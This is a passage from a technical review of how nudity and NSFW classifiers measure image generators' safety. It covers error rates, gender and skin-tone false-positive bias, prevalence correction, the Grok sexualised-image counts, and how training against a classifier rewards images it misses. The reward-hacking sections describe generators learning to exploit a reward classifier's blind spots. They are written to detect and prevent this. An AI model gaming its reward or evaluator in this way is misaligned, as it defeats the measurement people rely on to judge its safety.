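| Source of images | Images with at least one part detected | Parts missed | Parts wrongly detected |
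|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet dataset | 68.00% | 379 | 2 |
| LAION | 58.00% | 446 | 2 |
| Generated | 73.33% | 215 | 13 |

The paper gives the missed detections for generated images as 11.94% of all 1,800 checks, including checks for body parts that an image didn't show. This figure can't be compared directly with a recall of 56.86%, which counts only the parts that were shown. If the 300 images showed two of the six parts on average, there were 600 parts to find, and NudeNet missed 36% of them.

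The share of images with at least one part detected is closer to recall, since one detection is enough for a flag. It is higher than in the main test, as expected for clear examples. But NudeNet still detected nothing in about 80 of the 300 generated images, so difficult pictures and doubtful labels can't fully explain its low recall. A lower threshold might have caught some of these images, but with more false alarms.

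### Photographs and generated images in UnsafeBench

In 2024, Qu and colleagues used UnsafeBench to test whether classifiers do worse on generated images than on real ones. They reported F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Their scores for sexual content were as follows:

| Classifier | Real images | AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
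| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| LAION's NSFW detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |

GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and LLaVA are vision-language models, and newer models have replaced all three. NudeNet here is the older whole-image classifier, so its scores don't apply to the body-part detector that most recent papers use.

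Five of the seven classifiers did worse on generated images. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier did better, probably because its developers trained it only on generated images. F1 also depends on how common sexual images are, so part of the change for any one classifier may come from the mix of images. That can't be the whole explanation, because all seven classified the same two sets and their scores moved in different directions.

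Stable Diffusion's safety checker did much better here than in the study of 400 images by Leng and colleagues. Across both sources combined, its F1 for sexual content was 0.785, the highest of the four classifiers that aren't vision-language models. This supports the suspicion that it came last in the Leng study because that study also included violence, hate and politics.

Qu and colleagues examined the generated images that the weaker classifiers had missed. Many were in an artistic style, and many were grids of small pictures. They then tested classifiers on 17 real images and edited versions of them, and accuracy generally fell as either feature became stronger. The test covered violence as well as sex, and 17 images are too few for precise error rates.

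The wording of the prompt also affected the vision-language models. GPT-4V's overall F1 across the 11 unsafe categories was 0.61 when the researchers simply asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe. It rose to 0.68 when they added their own definitions to the prompt, and to 0.71 when they also told the model to forget its own definition. They counted refusals as "unsafe". A measured error rate therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt and rule for refusals, and changing any of these requires a new test.

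In DataIGM, which appeared a year later, NudeNet's detector had slightly higher recall on generated images than on real ones, while Q16's was much lower. These results don't support a general rule that generated images are harder to classify. Both studies suggest that training on generated images helps. Qu and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA on their own labelled images, and it had the best results of the classifiers they compared on five outside datasets.

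F1 alone isn't enough to correct the percentage of images a classifier flags. On DataIGM's generated images, NudeNet has a precision of 99.58% and a recall of 56.86%, which give an F1 of about 0.72. A classifier with these values swapped would have the same F1. If half the images were nude, NudeNet would flag 29% of them all, and the other classifier would flag 88%.

### False positives by group

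A single false-positive rate can hide large differences between kinds of harmless image. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three classifiers on two collections of photographs, Google Conceptual Captions, which comes from across the web, and MSCOCO, which shows everyday scenes. They treated all the photographs as safe, so they counted every flag as a false positive. Annotators had already recorded the perceived gender of the people in the photographs.

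| Classifier | Web images, women | Web images, men | Everyday scenes, women | Everyday scenes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| LAION's CLIP classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

LAION's classifier flagged women in the web images about 28 times as often as men. The researchers found that most of the flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. Some of the web images may have been revealing enough for a strict viewer to agree with the flag, so 18.5% could be too high. This objection applies less to the everyday scenes, where the classifier still flagged women six times as often as men.

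Maps of the pixels that most affected each result often highlighted women's faces, especially for LAION's classifier. The safety checker also reacted to sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin. For LAION's classifier on web images, the rates were 8.4% and 1.9%. Leu and colleagues advise caution about this difference because the collections contain about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin. Among age groups, the safety checker's rate was highest for children, at 9.1%, and many of the flagged pictures showed babies undressed or in nappies.

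The researchers used 11,685 pictures without people as a control. NSFW-CNN flagged 10 of them, LAION's classifier flagged 1, and the safety checker flagged 131. The paper gives NSFW-CNN's rate as 0.397%, but 10 in 11,685 is 0.09%. The presence of people therefore increases that classifier's false alarms more than the printed figure suggests.

These differences can make a generator appear to have become safer. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 harmless pictures, 700 of women and 300 of men, and LAION's classifier makes mistakes at the same rates as on the web images. The classifier flags about 132 of them. The generator is then changed, and its next 1,000 harmless pictures show 300 women and 700 men. The classifier flags about 60 of these. The flagged rate has fallen from 13% to 6%, although neither set contained a sexual image. A method for removing nudity could plausibly have this effect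 if it also made the generator less likely to draw women.

Leu and colleagues measured only false positives, partly because they lacked reliable collections of NSFW images and had ethical concerns about downloading them. The audit therefore can't show whether the classifiers also miss sexual images of some groups more often than others. The audit also used photographs, so the false positive rates may differ for generated images of people.

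### Correcting a flagged rate

If researchers know a classifier's error rates, they can estimate the true share of sexual images from the flagged rate. The flagged images consist of sexual images that the classifier caught and other images that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

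Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the earlier hypothetical example, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flagged 24 of 100 images. The formula gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, which matches the 20 images that people judged sexual.

Suppose a paper reports a flagged rate of 2%, and the error rates from DataIGM's generated images apply. If the classifier was NudeNet, the estimated share of images that show nudity is (0.02 − 0.0024) / (0.5686 − 0.0024), or about 3.1%. If it was Q16, the estimate is (0.02 − 0.0076) / (0.0578 − 0.0076), or about 25%.

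The estimate for Q16 is also very unstable. Q16 barely distinguishes nude images from others, so the denominator is small and the correction can't help much. If the flagged rate were 3% instead of 2%, the estimate would rise from 25% to 45%, while NudeNet's would rise only from 3.1% to 4.9%. Q16's error rates are uncertain too. With 4,000 harmless test images, its false-positive rate could reasonably be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.0%, which alone moves the estimate between about 20% and 29%.

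When a classifier has the same error rates on two models' images, the gap between the models' flagged rates is the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. For NudeNet, that factor is 0.566, so a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 5.7 points. The models still rank in the correct order, apart from chance.

### When sexual images are rare

NudeNet's precision of 99.58% on generated images applies to a collection in which half the images are nude. Suppose a generator produces 100,000 images and 0.5%, or 500, are sexual. With the same error rates, NudeNet flags 284 of those 500 and 239 of the other 99,500. Its precision is then 284 out of 523, or about 54%. Precision drops because harmless images now far outnumber sexual ones, so false positives make up a larger share of the flagged images.

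| True share of sexual images | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.55% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 5.90% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 1.37% | 82.9% |
| 0.5% | 0.52% | 54.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.30% | 19.2% |
| 0% | 0.24% | 0% |

At a true share of 0.5%, the flagged rate is almost exactly right only because the 216 missed images and the 239 false alarms nearly cancel out. The flagged rate is too low when sexual images are more common than that and too high when they are rarer.

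False alarms also make a very effective method look less effective than it is. If the true share of sexual images falls from 10% to 0.1%, a hundredfold drop, the flagged rate falls only about twentyfold. False alarms keep the flagged rate from falling below 0.24%, even if the generator stops producing sexual images.

On the 4,703 I2P prompts, a false-positive rate of 0.24% would produce about 11 flagged images even if none were sexual. The best published results are close to this number, so Kumar and colleagues' total of 15 detected body parts after training, for example, could be mostly false alarms. NudeNet may well have a different error rate on their images, and someone could settle the question in a few minutes by looking at the flagged ones.

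### When the correction fails

The correction works only if the error rates hold for the images in question. DataIGM shows how badly it can go wrong otherwise. The table gives the estimated true rate for a flagged rate of 2%, using the error rates from each source of images in turn:

| Source of the error rates | NudeNet | Q16 |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet dataset | 3.0% | −71% |
| LAION | 2.6% | −7% |
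| Generated images | 3.1% | 25% |

NudeNet's estimates are close together. Two of Q16's are negative, which is impossible for a share of images. An estimate is negative when the flagged rate is lower than the assumed false-positive rate. Unless the gap is small enough to be due to chance, the error rates must be wrong for those images. They can also be wrong when the estimate is positive.

Error rates are particularly likely to change after safety training. Suppose the original generator produces 160 obvious nudes and 40 borderline sexual images out of 1,000, and a classifier catches 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the borderline ones. To keep the example simple, it makes no false alarms. Safety training then removes most of the obvious nudes but none of the borderline images:

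| Generator | Obvious | Borderline | All sexual images | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 40 | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| After training | 10 | 40 | 50 | 21 | 42% |

The number of sexual images falls by 75%, but the number of flagged images falls by 87%. Correcting the new flagged count with the original recall of 78% gives an estimate of 27 sexual images, when there are 50. The classifier is as good at each kind of image as before, but the mix of images has changed. If the generator was trained using the same classifier's scores, training may also have favoured images that the classifier gets wrong.

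False-positive rates can change as well. An altered generator may draw more distorted bodies, fewer people or more swimwear, and each of these changes may make a classifier more or less likely to flag an image by mistake.

Liu and colleagues developed their own classifier to replace NudeNet. Its recall on generated test images was 98.98%, compared with 56.86% for NudeNet. But all those test images came from the original Stable Diffusion, and the researchers then used the classifier to compare ten altered models. Its error rates could be quite different on those models' images.

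### Labelling a sample from each model

Researchers can avoid borrowed error rates by having people label random samples of flagged and unflagged images from every model they compare, then weighting the results as in an agreement study. If *q* is the flagged rate, *p*₁ the share of the flagged sample that people judge sexual, and *p*₀ the same share for the unflagged sample, then:

true rate = *q* × *p*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *p*₀

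The classifier only divides the images into two groups here, so its mistakes don't bias the estimate. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty from sampling, is:

SE = √[*q*² *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + (1 − *q*)² *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀]

where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of labelled images in the two samples. The estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval.

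Suppose a classifier flags 200 of 10,000 images. People label 100 of the flagged images and find that 75 are sexual, then label 1,000 of the unflagged images and find that 12 are. The estimated share of sexual images is 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.012, or about 2.7%, with an interval from 2.0% to 3.4%. Labelling 1,100 images at random would have given a margin of nearly 1.0 percentage point instead of 0.7, so using the classifier to divide the images gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

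Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the unflagged images, because there are so many of them. Checking only the flagged images takes less time and corrects the false alarms, but it gives no information about misses. Here the unflagged images include about 118 sexual ones, compared with about 150 among the flagged images.

A small sample of unflagged images doesn't help much either. When people find no sexual images in a sample of *n*, the true share could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. If they label 100 unflagged images and find none, up to about 3% of the 9,800 unflagged images could be sexual, which is nearly 300 images and more than the classifier flagged. The interval formula is misleading here because it gives a standard error of zero for the unflagged group, so researchers need an exact method when the counts are very small.

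The intervals also help show whether one model is safer than another. If a second model's estimate is 3.6% with a margin of 0.7 points, it differs from the first by 0.9 points, but the margin on that difference is about 1.0, so the labels don't establish which model produces fewer sexual images. Researchers would need to label more images or report that they can't tell the two apart.

### The Grok estimate of January 2026

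The same questions arise when a classifier's output becomes a headline figure. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posts images on the social network X when users ask for them. In late December 2025, many users began asking it to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2026) gives the best-known count of the results: about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 showed children.

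The organisation took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million. It used GPT-4.1-mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each image was sexualised, whether it was photorealistic and how old the people in it were. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports the model's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. According to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the analysis counted 12,995 sexualised images in the sample, or 65%, and scaled this up to 3,002,712 across all the images.

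That total is far too exact. With a random sample of 20,000, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images either way. The classifier's errors could matter much more. The true number of positives is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If the classifier's F1 is 95%, it could have a precision of 90.5% and perfect recall, which would mean about 2.7 million sexualised images. It could also have perfect precision and a recall of 90.5%, which would mean about 3.3 million. If both were 95%, the errors would cancel and the estimate would be about right.

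This range is valid only if the 95% refers to the judgement of sexualised content and to images like those in the sample. The model made several judgements, and a single figure can't describe all of them. Labelling 500 flagged and 500 unflagged images by hand would have reduced the uncertainty to about 1.5 points, or roughly 70,000 images.

The estimate for children rests on 101 images. At such a low rate, false alarms could seriously inflate it, since wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other images would have added about 100 more. According to Red Hot Cyber, the researchers checked every image of a child by hand to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 for the full total, but the true number could be higher because checking flagged images doesn't recover any that the model missed.

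The definition of "sexualised" was broad. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes it as covering photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids. An ordinary bikini photograph would count, so the 65% can't be compared with a nudity rate from NudeNet. The organisation also didn't analyse the prompts or the original pictures. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that the organisation couldn't tell which images were edits of real photographs, whether an original was already sexualised, or whether the people shown had consented.

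*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes a New York Times study of 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One model detected women, another classified images as sexual or not, and reporters then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper's "conservative" estimate was that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images from a nine-day period, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. An image counted only if both models flagged it, so a miss by either one would lower the total.

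AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. This suggests about 43% of the images showed women in minimal clothing, close to the Times's 41%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, and AI Forensics used data available by 2 January and warned against generalising beyond them. Still, three organisations using different classifiers all found that a large share of Grok's images were sexualised or showed people in very little clothing, and their evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for any exact total.

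## Why the training reward should not grade the result

Error rates measured on one set of images may not hold for another. Training a generator with a reward makes this especially likely, because the generator moves towards whatever the reward classifier scores well, and that includes the classifier's mistakes. The argument for using a different evaluator has five steps:

1. The evaluator's job is to estimate how many images people would call sexual.
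2. Every classifier systematically misses some kinds of sexual image.
3. Training against a classifier makes safe images more likely, but also sexual images that the classifier misses.
4. The classifier's error rates from before training therefore no longer hold.
5. A classifier with different misses doesn't have this problem, because training never favoured the images that it misses.

If a researcher defines success as a low score on the reward classifier, a result of 0% means only that the generator has learned to produce images that this classifier scores low. Most readers want to know whether the images contain sexual content.

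A generator can learn to produce images that a classifier misses only if the misses are systematic rather than random. Misses usually cluster because a classifier tends to give similar images similar scores. Qu and colleagues, for example, found that many of the generated images missed by weaker classifiers were in an artistic style, which a generator can learn.

### How training rewards a miss

Suppose a generator produces four images from one prompt: a clothed figure, a painted nude and two photographic nudes. The reward classifier misses the painted nude, giving it the same 0.05 probability of being sexual as the clothed figure, and gives each photographic nude 0.95. If the reward is one minus that probability, the rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05, or +1, +1, −1 and −1 after scaling within the group. The update therefore favours the painted nude as much as the clothed figure.

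In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that reward hacking comes from this kind of tie. A reward compresses many qualities into one number, so by simple arithmetic very different outputs can get the same score. On their account, a higher score usually means a better output early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards unusual outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score is a poor guide.

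Training also affects false alarms, because it discourages harmless images that the classifier wrongly flags. A generator trained against LAION's classifier, which wrongly flags many harmless images of women, might draw women less often.

### An example with 1,200 images

Suppose the original generator produces 1,200 images, and people would call 300 of them sexual. The reward classifier flags 200 of these, misses the other 100 and makes no false alarms. Training then stops the generator from producing images like the 200 flagged, without changing the relative proportions of the other images. Of the next 1,000 images, 100 are sexual, but the reward classifier misses them all, so the rate it measures is 0%.

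Now suppose three other classifiers each flag 171 of the original 300 sexual images, also without false alarms. That is a recall of 57%, about what Liu and colleagues measured for NudeNet on generated images. The three differ only in how far their misses overlap with those of the reward classifier:

| Evaluator | Recall on images the reward classifier misses | Rate for the original generator | Rate after training |
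|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Reward classifier | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Separate classifier, unrelated misses | 57% | 14.3% | 5.7% |
| Separate classifier, overlapping misses | 20% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| Separate classifier, same misses | 0% | 14.3% | 0% |

The classifier with unrelated misses gives too low a rate both times, but it measures the improvement correctly, since its rate and the true share both fall by 60%. Dividing its 5.7% rate by its recall of 57% also gives the true share, 10%. The same correction doesn't work for the reward classifier, because zero divided by its old recall of 67% is still zero.

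The three separate classifiers have the same recall on the original generator's images, so they would look equally good in a test on those images alone. After training, their measured rates of sexual content in the same output are 5.7%, 2.0% and 0%. By then, recall matters on the images that the reward classifier misses, and measuring it requires human labels.

In this example, the original generator already produced the kind of sexual image that the classifier misses, and training only removed the other kinds. Training could do worse by making the missed images more common, or by leading the generator to produce new kinds that the classifier also misses.

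### Reward hacking in image generators

The best evidence that training exploits a reward's flaws in this way comes from rewards for image quality. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, a generator built on a multimodal language model, with several rewards in turn. One was HPS, which predicts how much people will like an image. Another was Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present. A third, ORM, came from a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Another run combined HPS with Grounding DINO. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, during which the researchers tracked eight existing measures.

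Training on each reward mainly improved that reward's own score and those of closely related measures. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM lowered human preference and aesthetic scores. Training on HPS raised those scores but made the images match their prompts less closely. It also produced garish, over-saturated images, and the scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining two rewards made training more stable but solved only part of the problem.

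Under every reward, the images often contained duplicated limbs, distorted objects or figures that merged into one another. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, in which one image had such a fault and the other didn't. They checked which one each reward scored higher:

| Reward | Sound image higher | Tie | Faulty image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
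| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did little better than chance, and the object detector and ORM usually gave both images the same score. If a reward doesn't score sound images higher than faulty ones, training on it won't teach the generator to avoid the fault.

The study's evidence on whether images became worse overall is more mixed. On a separate benchmark scored by GPT-4o, training the larger version of Janus-Pro on HPS raised its aesthetic score from 0.553 to 0.653 but lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 and consistency with the prompt from 0.434 to 0.416. Here the reward clearly improved what it measures at the expense of other qualities. For the smaller version, all three scores rose. The researchers also built a detector for faulty images, and none of the existing rewards meaningfully improved the images' scores on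 it during training. This shows that training failed to remove the faults, but it doesn't show that training added more.

### Earlier experiments with language models

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured the effect more precisely in language models. The researchers wanted to compare a reward with what people prefer at many stages of optimisation, but collecting that many human judgements would have cost too much. They used a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller "proxy" models. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

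The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The researchers fitted curves to the gold score using *d*, which measures how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For reinforcement learning, the curve was:

gold score = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

They also tested best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its curve was:

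gold score = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly further optimisation reverses them. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at *d* = 1.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 12 answers. It falls back to its starting value when choosing the best of about 1,400. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to *n* = 60,000.

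Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the model, yet choosing outputs by their score is enough to exploit a proxy. This matters later for how researchers choose between models.

Gao and colleagues suggest two effects, the first being noise in the proxy's scores. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of any gain in the score is real. But with well-behaved noise, true quality would still rise, only more slowly. They attribute its eventual fall mostly to distribution shift, as optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

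A better reward delays the problem. In the 2022 experiments, larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the data helps. In their simplified model, the true gain can't exceed:

σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

*K* is the divergence from the original model, *M* is the number of labelled comparisons, *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is the spread in true quality. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit. More comparisons raise it very slowly. If *p* is 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million multiplies the limit by only about 1.4. The predicted pattern closely fitted the results of tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

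Both studies used text and a model's ratings in place of people's. Gao and colleagues warn that their results might not apply in real settings, partly because reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold model failed to detect some of the same faults as the proxies, the true decline could be larger than the measured decline.

### Evidence for nudity classifiers in particular

None of the rewards Hong and colleagues tested was a nudity classifier. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, which does use one as a reward, warns that a poor detector could lead to images that fool it but still contain the concept. It suggests combining several rewards or using human evaluation as a safeguard, but it doesn't test whether such images appeared. A direct test would compare human labels with the reward classifier's scores at several stages of training. The other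 studies of nudity training discussed so far don't seem to include this test either, though someone may well have run it elsewhere.

The closest evidence comes from the small network that Han and Lee trained to imitate their detectors' combined score. On images from the untouched generator, the network missed 4% of those that the combined score counted as unsafe. This rose to 6% once the trained controller was steering the generator, and to between 9% and 17% under three kinds of attack.

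The rise from 4% to 6% is small, and it shows only how far the copy departed from the detectors it imitated. If both the copy and the detectors missed a nude, the comparison wouldn't count it as an error. The scores cover violence and other unsafe content as well as nudity.

The case for training against one nudity classifier and grading with another rests mainly on the arithmetic and on evidence from other rewards. That seems enough to justify running a second classifier, which takes little extra work, but not to conclude that a published result is wrong because the researchers graded it with their reward.

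### Degrees of separation

Evaluators can be more or less separate from the reward. From least to most separate, the main options are:

| Evaluator | What it is likely to share with the reward classifier |
|---|---|
| The same classifier | Every miss |
| A copy distilled from it | Most misses, with some new ones |
| Another classifier on the same CLIP network | Misses caused by details that CLIP leaves out |
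| A classifier with a different design and training data | Misses common to most classifiers |
| Human labels | Very little, if the annotators don't see the scores |

Han and Lee's distilled copy would be a poor measure of their own system, because the better it imitates the detectors, the more of the detectors' misses it repeats. A copy can still look like a separate classifier in a paper, since it has its own name and weights.

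Classifiers built on the same CLIP network can miss the same images even if different teams trained them on different labels. If CLIP gives a nude and a clothed figure almost the same vector, a classifier that receives only the vector can hardly tell them apart. But classifiers can use different parts of the vector, and developers sometimes fine-tune CLIP itself, so their misses can differ. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, training on HPS also raised the Aesthetic Score but didn't consistently raise PickScore. All three measures use CLIP. A shared network is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't guarantee that two scores will rise together.

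Evaluating with a classifier of a different design helps more, especially if it was trained on different data. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning* trains with a whole-image classifier and evaluates with NudeNet, a body-part detector. *ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026, a different team from Han and Lee) makes a similar choice. It is hard to know how much the training data differ when developers don't publish them, and two developers could easily have collected pictures from the same websites.

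Human labels come closest to what the evaluator is meant to estimate. Some reward classifiers were trained on flawed human labels, but a new panel with clear instructions could avoid many of the same mistakes.

Researchers can check how independent two classifiers are without knowing how they were built. They need images from the trained generator that people judge to be sexual but the reward classifier does not flag. If the second classifier flags about the same share of these as of sexual images in general, its misses are probably unrelated to the reward classifier's. With 100 such images, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 57% from 20% in the earlier example.

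### Shared errors and weaker evaluators

Separate classifiers may still make the same mistakes. On Hong and colleagues' pairs of images, none of the rewards built on CLIP, an object detector and a vision-language model reliably penalised faulty images. Unusual drawing styles or half-covered bodies could similarly cause errors in most nudity classifiers.

If the reward classifier and the separate one both flag nearly 0% of images, the generator may be safe, or both classifiers may be missing the same images. A high score from the separate classifier is more useful because it prompts a check that the reward classifier's score alone would not. If the reward classifier flags 0% and the separate one flags 5.7%, somebody should look at the flagged images to see whether they contain nudity or are false alarms.

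Another objection is that the reward may be the better classifier, since developers have good reason to train on the most accurate one available. Evaluation would then rely on a weaker one. In the 1,200-image example, the reward classifier did have higher recall before training, 67% against 57%, but its recall was zero afterward.

Even a much more accurate reward classifier, though very good for training, can't measure the sexual images it misses. If it had caught 285 of the original 300 sexual images, 15 would have been left among 915 images, or 1.6%. The generator would be far safer, but the reward classifier would again flag 0% of the images, while the separate classifier with unrelated misses would flag about 0.9%.

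An evaluator must be accurate at detecting sexual content as well as separate from the training reward. Q16 found only about 6% of the generated nudes in Liu and colleagues' test, so it would be a poor measure of nudity however separate it was. If the only accurate classifier available has already served as the reward, labelling a few hundred images by hand is a better use of time than running a bad classifier on thousands.

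### Choosing by the evaluator's score

An evaluator can influence a result even if no generator trains on its scores. Researchers may save several versions of a model during training and publish the one with the lowest flagged rate, which is best-of-*n* selection applied to models instead of answers.

Part of the effect is luck. Suppose ten versions each produce exactly 40 sexual images in 1,000. An evaluator with 57% recall and no false alarms would flag about 23 images per version on average, but the lowest of the ten counts would typically be about 18. Publishing that count would make the model look about a fifth safer than the average count would. Running the chosen version again on new prompts and seeds would remove this error.

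Retesting the chosen version on new images doesn't help if it scored well because it produces more of the images the evaluator misses. The evaluator will miss such images again. Only a different evaluator, or people, would find them.

Han and Li trained on one classifier and evaluated with another, NudeNet, so NudeNet's scores played no direct part in training. But they also compared five settings for the weights in their reward, using NudeNet's results on the sexual I2P prompts. The share of images without detected nudity ranged from 81.95% to 97.96%, and they used the setting that scored highest. If they generated one image for each of the 931 prompts, NudeNet flagged 168 images at the worst setting and 19 at the best, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The best setting probably does produce less nudity, but NudeNet was no longer fully held out, because Han and Li used its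 results to help choose the model as well as to evaluate it.

This kind of selection is much weaker than training. By the formula for best-of-*n* sampling, choosing the best of five gives a divergence (*d*²) of 0.8, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000. The comparison is loose because the formula describes choosing among answers, not models, but it suggests that a few choices will usually do less harm than thousands of training updates.

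Selection also happens across a whole field. Many papers on concept erasure rank methods by NudeNet's detections on the same I2P prompts. Kumar and colleagues report 15 detections for their method and between 18 and 23 for strong recent ones. Researchers have an incentive to pursue and publish ideas that lower this count and to drop the rest. After several years, the surviving methods may be partly adapted to what NudeNet misses, even if no developer trained on NudeNet or cheated. Readers could not detect this from any single paper.

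The usual remedy in machine learning is to use one test to make choices and another to measure the final result. Here, researchers would choose settings and saved versions with one evaluator, then run a second evaluator once, at the end, on new prompts. If they change the method because they dislike the final result, the second evaluator has also been used for selection. For comparisons across a field, it would help to change the evaluator from time to time and collect new human labels for the leading methods.

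### Uses of the reward score

The reward score is still worth recording and reporting. Training has to compute it anyway, and if it doesn't rise, the generator isn't learning what the researchers are trying to teach it, so there is little point in paying annotators to look at the images.

The training score is most informative when compared with a separate score. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between the proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far the model has exploited the proxy. A researcher training against a nudity classifier could likewise plot the share of images it flags beside the share flagged by a separate classifier. The two rates will rarely be equal, even at the start, but if the training classifier's rate keeps falling while the other levels off, a person should check the latest images.

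A safety reward also does not measure what abilities the generator has lost. When Han and Li trained with the safety reward alone in one test, the share of images without detected nudity rose from 90.76% to 96.13% between epochs 10 and 50, but the CLIP score for how well images matched ordinary prompts fell from 31.05 to 29.84. They therefore added a second reward for matching a description of the image with the sexual words removed.

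## What studies with a separate evaluator found

Five studies from 2026 use a reward to train an image generator, or a controller attached to one, to avoid sexual content. Four take their main nudity count from a detector that the reward doesn't use. The fifth, by Han and Lee, reports its main results with the same detectors it used in training and adds Q16 as a check.

| Study | What the reward uses | What measures safety | What they share |
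|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Lee | NudeNet, OpenAI's moderation service, CLIP, an aesthetic score based on CLIP | NudeNet and the moderation service; Q16 as a check | Both detectors in the main test; CLIP in the Q16 test |
| Han and Li | NSFW-Detection-DL, CLIP, automatic captions | NudeNet; a fine-tuned Q16 | CLIP in the Q16 test |
| Kumar and colleagues | HPSv2, a version of CLIP trained on human preferences | NudeNet; Q16 | CLIP in the Q16 test |
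| *FlowErase-RL* | NSFW-Detection-DL, CLIP | NudeNet | No known component |
| *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning* | Falconsai's detector | NudeNet | No known component |

The reward that Kumar and colleagues use contains no nudity detector. They take the average CLIP vector of five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", subtract the average vector of three unsafe phrases, and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives a safe direction, *v*. If a prompt's vector *z*ₜ points away from *v*, the reward compares the image's vector *z*ᵢ with a shifted version of the prompt:

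reward = *z*ᵢ · (*z*ₜ + α*v*) / ‖*z*ₜ + α*v*‖

The study sets α to 0.5. In a two-dimensional example where *v* is (0, 1) and the prompt is (0.8, −0.6), the shifted prompt is about (0.99, −0.12). An image that matches the original prompt exactly gets a reward of 0.87, and an image at (1, 0), which keeps the subject but drops the unsafe part, gets 0.99. Without the shift, the rewards would have been 1 and 0.8.

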